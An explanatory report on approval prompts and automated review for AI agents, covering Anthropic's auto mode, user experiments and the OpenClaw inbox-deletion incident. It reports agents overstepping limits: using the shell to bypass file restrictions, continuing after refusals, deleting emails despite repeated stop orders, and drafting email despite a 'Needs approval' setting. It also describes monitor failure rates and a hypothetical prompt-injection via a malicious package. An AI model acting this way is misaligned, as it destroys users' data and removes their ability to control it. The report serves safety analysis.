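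Refusing a request does not always help either. In 77 reports, agents used the shell to get around restrictions on the built-in file tools of Claude Code or another product, for example to read a file they were not supposed to open. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

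Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40 per cent involved the permanent loss of some or all of them. This figure may overstate how often agents' mistakes are permanent, because people are more likely to post about losing a project than about restoring a file in ten seconds.

For the same reason, the reports cannot show how dangerous it is to turn off the prompts. The 80 cases of automatic approval make up 28 per cent of the total, close to the 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but this does not mean that bypass mode adds almost no risk. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and the usage figure covers one product at one time. Many people who use bypass mode may also follow Anthropic's advice and run the agent where it can do little harm.

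Zhong and colleagues propose showing users what an agent has done to their files instead of the commands it asks to run. They built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside for review. At the end of a session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because a password leak can't be undone.

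In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less user input than the usual arrangement and had the same 99 per cent success rate. A tired developer could still accept the list of changes without reading it, but would make that decision once per session instead of dozens of times.

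## Automated review in place of the user's approval

In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code, giving users another way to avoid approval prompts. A second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run, and the user sees a prompt only in certain cases. By the end of September auto mode was the default in Claude Code, and a month later Anthropic began extending it to its consumer apps. The main evidence in its favour is a study in which the second model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did.

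### From research preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on Claude's Team plan. Anthropic presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. In an engineering post of 25 March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

By August, Anthropic had switched to comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and reported that auto mode did at least as well on every measure. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or their organisation had set a different default. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the extra computing the review requires.

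Auto mode stayed optional in August for enterprise customers and for developers who use Claude through a cloud provider. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code then made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, according to Anthropic's documentation. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. But in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses another mode. Administrators can also turn auto mode off entirely.

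On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. These apps now carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) describes how a user can start with a quick question and hand over a whole project in the same conversation. The new default therefore reaches many people who have never written a program.

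Enterprise administrators were to get an email before the default changed in their apps. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 do not list this change, but they also have no entry for the October rollout on the other plans, so the missing entry is weak evidence that Enterprise customers were still waiting.

### How the review works

Auto mode keeps the user's deny and ask rules but suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, until the user leaves the mode. The agent can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without review, since a programmer can inspect and undo the edits later. Most shell commands, web requests and actions in connected apps go to the reviewing model.

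The reviewing model receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewing model that, for example, the user had already agreed. It also left out the results of tool calls, because a file or web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

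If the agent tries to delete job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewing model cannot check whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up, because it is not given the agent's explanations and results. Anthropic tried including them, but the model then did worse at recognising overreach. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

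The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

The model has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than deciding whether the action relates to the user's request. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. These examples come from Anthropic's log of incidents among its own staff.

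| Situation | What the agent tried | Reason to block it |
|---|---|---|
| The user said "clean up old branches" | Delete branches on the shared server | She may have meant only the copies on her own computer |
| The user said "cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | It could belong to someone else |
| The agent could not log in to a service | Search the computer for other access keys | The keys could be for a different task |
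| A safety check stopped a software release | Try again with the check turned off | The release could affect systems that other people use |

By default, auto mode also blocks releasing software to a live system, permanently destroying files that existed before the session, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. It allows routine work such as installing packages that the project already lists. Anthropic designed the model never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

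When the model blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The user gets a notification and can open a list of recently blocked actions and let Claude retry one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in the prompt. If nobody is there to answer, as in a scheduled overnight run, Claude continues working without taking the action.

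The user can also lift many blocks by telling Claude that an action is allowed. According to Anthropic, however, "you can force-push" has no effect unless she also names the branch, and her approval normally covers only one action. If she says "don't push", the reviewing model blocks every push until she withdraws the instruction. The model finds such instructions by rereading the conversation at each check, so an instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, whereas a deny rule stays in force.

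### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the review in March on three sets of actions. A false alarm is a harmless action that the model blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

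The second stage cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but the system then missed about nine of the 52 real cases of overreach instead of three or four. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Some of these cases were in the test because an employee had refused the action at the time, so at least some programmers catch overreach when they see a prompt.

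In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the model took this as permission to force-push. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the model's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

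These figures may be out of date. The reviewing model in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has added many rules. The August announcement did not include a new false-alarm rate.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, most of the actions an automated review blocks could be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The review then blocks about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are false alarms. A user who regularly checks the list of blocked actions could get used to allowing them, much as Chrome users got used to clicking through certificate warnings.

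For the same reason, a count of blocks is poor evidence that the review works. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that roughly 10 per cent of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block, and takes this as a sign that the review is "doing real work". But at the March rate, false alarms alone would put a block in 10 per cent of sessions if each session had about 26 harmless actions.

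### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the model with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

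Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

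Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have stopped 943 of the more than 1,000 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 800 more than the tester alone would have stopped and six more than the model alone. Adding the tester to the model would also bring back all the prompts that auto mode is supposed to remove.

The testers also did worse on the dangerous commands that the model missed, refusing only 5 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the model to identify as dangerous.

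Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. After 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5 per cent, while the model's rate stayed the same. Habituation and approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was random, so testers who answered more prompts may have differed in other ways, for example by working faster.

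The 17 per cent is in some ways more surprising than the 5, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many prompts. Repetition during the session therefore cannot be the main reason for their low score. Students in the app store experiment at first rejected 87 per cent of risky apps, but they had passed a quiz on what to reject. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to files that weren't theirs.

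That last possibility is the main weakness of the study. A programmer has a reason to read a command that would delete her own work. She also knows the project and can notice when a command is unrelated to it. The testers had neither advantage, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual.

Even if real users refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 54 per cent, still well below the model's rate. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of Anthropic's incidents were dangerous only because of what the user had or had not said. The March miss rate on real overreach is a better guide to those cases, but Anthropic has no equivalent figure for people.

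The study also leaves out false alarms by the testers, and the model's 89 per cent means little without the low false-alarm rate from March. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated either measurement, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged each one. The model rated how serious the harm was, from 0 for a harmless change on the user's own computer to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

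Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. These users had their own work at stake, which answers one objection to the study of testers.

But users chose their own mode, and those doing dangerous work may well have preferred manual approval. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even if manual approval is just as safe. Auto mode sessions probably run longer, though, which would bias the comparison the other way by giving the agent more opportunities to do harm.

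The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that 63 in every 100,000 sessions go badly wrong in each mode, and the systems flag all of them. If they flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions, the rate is 6.3 per cent. If they flag 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more suspicious-looking activity, the rate is 2.4 per cent, although auto mode has prevented nothing. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the rate of serious harm among all sessions or assign users to the two modes at random.

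### The remaining 11 per cent

Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objected that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in something an agent reads than about the agent's accidents. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped most or all of the attacks in tests by outside firms, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

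Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a certain tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks like a normal part of the job, and he is not sure how any version of auto mode could recognise the danger. A person reading an approval prompt would have the same problem. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm, so that less depends on anyone's judgement of a command.

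Anthropic does not appear to have answered him directly. In its announcement, it had already conceded that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It implied that the alternative was worse, since the testers let through 86 per cent.

Auto mode let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did, but how reassuring that is depends on how people use it. If users give agents eight times as much risky work, as many dangerous commands will run as before. Users are giving agents more freedom. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from ten in the evening until five in the morning.

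Small risks also add up for a single user. If each dangerous command independently has an 11 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 69 per cent. Whether that matters depends on what the agent can reach and whether the user has a backup.

### Consent to actions the user does not see

A user who reads an approval prompt and clicks "Allow" consents to one particular action. In auto mode, she consents to a task, and the reviewing model infers from her words whether the task includes a given action. She may not know that her wording partly determines what the agent is allowed to do, and may give an instruction as loosely as she would to a colleague who could ask what she meant.

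A user who approved every prompt without reading it loses little under automated review, because her clicks carried no information about what she wanted. A careful user loses more, because the prompts kept her informed about the work and let her refuse harmless actions she wanted done differently. Auto mode mainly checks for danger. If Claude moves the meeting with Jane on the wrong Thursday, the reviewing model is unlikely to block the change because it is small, easy to undo and close to what the user asked for. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going instead of asking clarifying questions, so the user has fewer chances to say which Thursday she meant.

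The change of default further weakens the user's consent. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he switched to auto mode in June, knowing what it did, but that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". In a terminal, Claude Code shows a notice only once, at the top of the first session that starts in auto mode by default. A user who overlooks it has accepted automated review only in the sense that she hasn't turned it off.

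Several customers in Vorwerck's article keep certain decisions for themselves. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Kunsman checks actions on live systems because "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens".

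These are engineers who know which settings to change. Most other people depend on the exceptions the developer has built in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the company's browser agent must get explicit permission in every mode before it enters sensitive information on a website. It may not buy anything or permanently delete emails in any mode. Because "no mode replaces your judgment", the guide advises users to stay close and review what Claude does when the work has real consequences.

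Plan approval could let users keep some control without bringing back all the prompts. The user would review one description of the work, and the model would check the individual steps. Claude Code already offers this. Claude in Chrome also used to present a plan, including the websites it intended to visit, to users who had chosen manual approval. In the newer version of its side panel, where auto mode is the default, it starts work without presenting a plan.

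## An experiment on approving an assistant's everyday actions

Most of the evidence on how people answer agents' approval prompts comes from programmers. In August 2026, Yan ran an experiment with people outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant as it handled email, travel, money and private data. It compared standing rules that participants wrote themselves with approval of each action and with automated review. The participants with rules let through the most overreach, even though rules let them forbid something before the assistant tried it.

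### A simulated day with 18 actions

The 113 participants, all adults living in the United States, took about 11 minutes on average and received $10. Each supervised the same simulated day. In the morning the assistant sorted the participant's inbox and calendar, in the afternoon it got her to the airport, and in the evening it finished her trip plans.

Eleven of the 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were needed to do what the participant had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The screen described each action in plain language, including any recipient or sum of money, but did not label which actions were overreach.

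One group of 34 people chose whether to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. Another 44 had automated review, in which a model let eight of the required actions run and passed the other ten actions to the participant. The model never blocked an action by itself. The ten it passed on included all seven overreach actions, so people in both groups had to decide on the same seven.

The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell under none of the rules and ran automatically.

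| Average per participant | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that the group using standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more overreach actions per person got through. The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

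A system can block more overreach by blocking more actions of every kind, so the completion of required actions matters too. Participants completed 94.1 per cent of required actions when each action needed approval and 96.9 per cent with automated review. The rate also stayed high with standing rules, where "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions.

The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40 per cent compared with approving each action, but did not reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. The rules group spent about 98 seconds per person answering prompts, so writing the rules probably took about half a minute. Reusing the same rules on another, similar day would save around 45 seconds.

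### How the rules led to more approvals

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask me first" for all four of their rules. The table shows what then happened to the group's 245 overreach actions, seven for each person.

| Rule covering the action | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
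| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the overreaching actions that ran, 90 per cent ran because the participant approved them when asked. All but two of the 35 participants approved at least one such action.

The group that approved each action allowed 40.3 per cent of the overreach. If the rules group had approved overreach at that rate when prompted, it would have approved about 80 overreach actions instead of 133. With its "never" rules, it would then have blocked about 61 per cent of overreach, slightly more than the 59.7 per cent blocked by the group that approved each action. The rules group did worse because of how people answered the prompts, not because of its few decisive rules, which blocked twice as much overreach as they let through.

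The rules group had the highest approval rate for every one of the seven overreach actions, including these four:

| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

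Most people in every group approved the airport call, and many would probably consider it helpful. Excluding that call, participants with standing rules still approved 61 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 32 per cent for those asked to approve each action and 40 per cent for those with automated review.

Approving overreach was not always a mistake, because a participant may have wanted the travel insurance she had not asked for. To separate what the task required from what people wanted, Yan had asked participants before the simulated day about two examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later received a prompt for the matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The rules did not bring the outcomes closer to people's earlier answers than automated review did (a difference of −3.3 points, with an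 interval from −10.8 to 4.2).

### Wanting to be asked and deciding in advance

Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. Someone who chooses "ask me first" has said how she wants to make the decision but has not made it. The option blocks nothing by itself, though it looks like a cautious compromise between "automatically" and "never".

The rule for private information shows the harm this can do. The assistant tried to access private information twice for each participant, to read bank transactions and messages, and both attempts were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked both without stopping any required action. Ten people chose "never", two chose "automatically" and 23 chose "ask me first". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests. In total, the assistant read private data in 36 of 70 cases, compared with 24 of 68 in the group that could not forbid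 it in advance.

Choosing "ask me first" was still reasonable because participants did not know what the assistant would try. The other three categories each contained both required actions and overreach. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport. Participants often gave different answers to the two examples in a category, and 53 of the 66 rules in those cases became "ask me first".

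But uncertainty about the category does not explain every "ask me first". In 22 cases, a participant had given the same answer to both examples, either "automatically" or "never". Participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of those cases and chose "ask me first" in 10. People apparently hesitated to set a lasting rule even when their answers were consistent.

None of this explains why the rules group approved more of the requests once the prompts appeared. The prompts may have reached more lenient people, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts. This must account for part of the difference in approval rates, but it cannot account for the difference in how much overreach was blocked, because that measure includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

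The people who approved each action answered 18 prompts and allowed the least overreach, while the group with standing rules answered about 11 and allowed more. Approval fatigue would predict that people who answer more prompts allow more overreach. The share of harmless prompts does not explain the differences in approval rates either, because the groups rank differently on the two measures. Harmless prompts made up 61 per cent of the prompts with approval of each action, 48 per cent with standing rules and 30 per cent with automated review.

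The remaining explanations are conjecture. People who had just written rules may have felt they had already taken precautions, and so examined each request less critically. They may also have treated "Ask me first" as a provisional yes and the later prompt as a final confirmation. People in the automated review group were told in the instructions that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which could have made its questions look more suspicious. That would not explain why people who had to decide on every action were also stricter than the rules group.

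An experiment could test the idea about precautions by giving some participants rules that somebody else had written. If those participants refused more requests than people who had written identical rules themselves, writing the rules would be part of the reason people refuse too few requests.

Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control. They also rated effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system, and none of the five ratings differed reliably between the rules group and the others. A company that tested the three designs only by asking users how in control they felt would have missed the difference in protection.

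### How far the result can be trusted

Participants had no real money or messages at risk. People may be more careful with their own bank account, or less careful after months with an assistant that has caused no trouble. An 11-minute session cannot show how habits form or whether people would revise their rules after a bad experience. Participants asked to approve each action refused about 60 per cent of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Plain descriptions may have helped, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

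A more specific weakness is how participants were assigned to groups. Yan first assigned them at random, but the rules group was still small, so Yan recruited 19 more people and put them all in it. These late recruits could have differed from the others. Even without them, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved each action (interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the automated review group (4.4 to 33.5). The late recruits therefore did not create the effect, although this comparison includes only 16 people from the rules group.

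The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, because it compared whole designs that differed in when people decided and how much each decision covered. The analysis of how people answered the prompts was exploratory, so it is better evidence of where the protection failed than of why it failed.

The main result depends on which actions counted as overreach, and Yan had no co-author to question that judgement. The study's materials do include the anonymised records and the analysis code, so others can check the calculations. No ethics board reviewed the study, because Yan had no access to one. Participants gave informed consent, and the lack of review is not in itself a reason to doubt the figures.

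### Narrower rules and predicted answers

Yan suggests that, before people choose "ask me first", the software show them which actions would trigger a prompt. The software could also propose narrower rules. If a user repeatedly approves messages to Jane, it could offer to allow those automatically and keep asking about new recipients. For actions that are easy to undo, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel before the assistant acts.

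Any such rule depends on software that can identify the actions it covers. Yan sorted the actions in the experiment by hand, but also built a classifier that sorts real tools using their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 previously unseen tools, its choice of the main type of action matched that of human labellers 90 per cent of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Passing uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. The classifier also assigns types to whole tools, so it cannot distinguish a message to Jane from a message to a stranger.

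People seem more willing to make lasting decisions when the question is narrow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imagined assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. For each item, participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could answer yes or no for now and ask to be consulted next time. On average, they chose "always" 34 per cent of the time and "never" 11 per cent, so 45 per cent of their decisions were lasting, compared with 19 per cent of the rules in Yan's experiment. The two studies asked different questions of different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

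Wu and colleagues also found that participants shared too much data. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant asked for data the task did not need. Participants shared this data 78 per cent of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38 per cent of the time even when they had judged it unnecessary.

The researchers then tried to predict people's decisions so that an assistant could ask less often. They gave a language model each person's earlier choices, personal details such as age and attitude to privacy, and confident predictions based on what similar people had chosen. The model predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when it answered only the 25.9 per cent of cases in which it was most confident, but the user would still have to decide the rest.

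A program that always answered "share" would have been right in 69 per cent of the test cases, because that is how often people chose to share. Without any earlier choices to learn from, the model did slightly worse, at 66.9 per cent. Choices from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent. With the full history, the model still predicted "share" in 15 per cent of the cases where the person had said "never".

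Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" decisions. They left out the cases in which people wanted to be asked again, which are probably harder to predict and which produced most of the prompts in Yan's experiment.

Even a correct prediction of the user's answer can lead to a bad decision. A model trained on the rules group's answers would predict that people want the assistant to read their private messages, since that group agreed to it 74 per cent of the time. Salerno and colleagues' warning against treating repeated approvals as settled preferences applies here too. A predictor would be safer if it could refuse requests or pass them to the user but not approve anything sensitive by itself, though users would then have more prompts to answer.

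### Whether the software follows the user's settings

In the simulation, the software followed each participant's rules exactly, but real products do not always do so. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the permission settings of five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval" and asked it to write one. Claude created the draft without showing a prompt, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval.

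The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who relies on "Needs approval" cannot know which other actions the software might treat as already approved. The only stricter setting blocks the action entirely.

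Withdrawing permission could also be difficult. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clearly labelled setting for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not have the model review file changes while approving emails herself. Companies change these products often, so some of the faults may no longer exist.

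Michael and Roesner also compared 21 research proposals for letting users control what agents may do. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software or the user's own decision instead of an AI model's judgement. None of the proposals fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The researchers recommend combining these qualities and telling users whenever a model makes a permission decision.

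These recommendations would make a "never" rule more dependable, but they would have changed little for Yan's participants, who mostly chose to be asked and then said yes.

### Asking midway instead of at the end

Prompts can also come at a bad time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied agents that work through a long task and show the user only the result. If the result is wrong, the user has to look back through the steps for the first mistake, correct it, and wait while the agent repeats everything from there.

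The researchers calculated when a check is worth the interruption. Their model uses the probability that each step succeeds and the time it takes to check, find a mistake and repeat a step. It calculates the expected time to finish the task for each possible position of the next check and selects the position with the shortest time.

In one test task, an agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds each. Each step had an 87.5 per cent chance of success, so the chance of getting all eight right was about 34 per cent. The table shows how much work the agent would have to repeat with an additional check after step 4, a position chosen here for illustration.

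| First mistake | Checked only at the end | Also checked after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 7 steps (140 s) | 3 steps (60 s) |
| Step 4 | 5 steps (100 s) | 1 step (20 s) |
| Step 7 | 2 steps (40 s) | 2 steps (40 s) |

The extra check saves 80 seconds of repeated work after either of the early mistakes. If the first mistake comes at step 7, the check saves nothing and adds the time the user spends looking.

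Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people and a simulated agent that made scripted mistakes. Checks during the task reduced the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each check also took 38 per cent less time on average, because the user only had to consider the most recent steps. Thirty-nine participants preferred checking midway.

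The result depends on the agents being unreliable. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look closely. If each of the eight steps in the shopping task succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the agent would complete the whole task correctly in 92 per cent of attempts. A midway check would then rarely find a mistake, and people could start approving it without reading, as they do with other prompts.

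The method also assumes that users recognise a mistake when they check, and it counts only time. Repeating a step cannot undo an email sent to the wrong person, so Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. They also found that people can misjudge when to check. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often got them wrong.

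## The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails it was told to ask about

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI safety and alignment research at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails she could delete. She told it to do nothing until she agreed. The agent began deleting emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The accident made her the most talked-about person at the company for a day, according to Fortune (2026).

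The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers, connect to services such as email, and control by chat message. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it instructions from her phone.

### Three minutes of telling it to stop

The same routine had worked well for weeks on what Yue called her toy inbox. Then, while the agent was archiving old mail in other accounts, she asked it to check her real inbox too and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

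Willison (2026) reproduced her screenshots of what followed. The agent searched the inbox 20 messages at a time, then turned to what it labelled the "nuclear option", which was to put everything older than 15 February in the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down all its processes.

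OpenClaw already had a stop command that did not depend on the model. People told Yue afterwards that a plain "stop" would have triggered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the software's tests covered only single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". Yue's longer messages probably went to the model as ordinary text.

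Version 2026.2.24 recognised more phrases as commands to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had typed both, though the release notes don't mention her. A stop phrase still has to be the whole message, presumably so that "stop the newsletter" doesn't halt the agent. Someone in a panic may well add a few words, so a stop button would be safer.

Most of the emails were probably recoverable. The agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of them, and its commands were for Gmail, where archived messages stay in the account. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, users can restore messages from the trash for up to 30 days. Yue might still have had trouble telling the messages the agent archived from those she had archived herself. Tom's Hardware does not report whether she got everything back.

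### Whether the agent lost the instruction or overrode it

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and for an agent that text includes every email it reads as well as the conversation. When the text reaches the limit, the software compacts older material into a summary, which may keep the task but leave out a condition. For example, "The user wants old email cleared from her accounts" would fairly describe what Yue's agent had been doing, but it omits the instruction to wait.

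Suppose the model can take in 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and each email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 100 emails fills a quarter of the space. A real inbox of 5,000 comes to 2.5 million tokens, so the software has to compact the conversation about 12 times. If each summary keeps the instruction 95 per cent of the time, the instruction survives all 12 in only 54 per cent of cases. (The figures are invented.)

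When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. If true, this contradicts Yue's explanation, because the model still had the instruction and acted against it. But Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the model could have given the same answer even if the original had been lost. Her explanation is more plausible, but she offered no record of what the summary contained.

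In the same reply, the agent said it had written a rule into its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file survives compaction. The model is therefore less likely to lose the instruction, but it can still misread or break the rule.

An enforced gate would have held back the deletion even if the model had forgotten the instruction to ask. OpenClaw has such a gate for commands. It can check each command against a list of approved programs and ask the user before running any program not on the list. It is unclear how Yue had set this up. Her agent managed the mailbox through a program called gog, and if a user approves all of gog, the agent can trash messages as well as search them without asking.

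An enforced rule also has to cover the way the agent carries out an action. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its Model Context Protocol tools and applies the user's rules to every call. It would not have caught Yue's deletions, because her agent ran them as commands on the computer instead of through those tools. The approval check can also have faults. The same OpenClaw release fixed one that could let a hidden command run behind misleading approval text.

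### What 200 successes can prove

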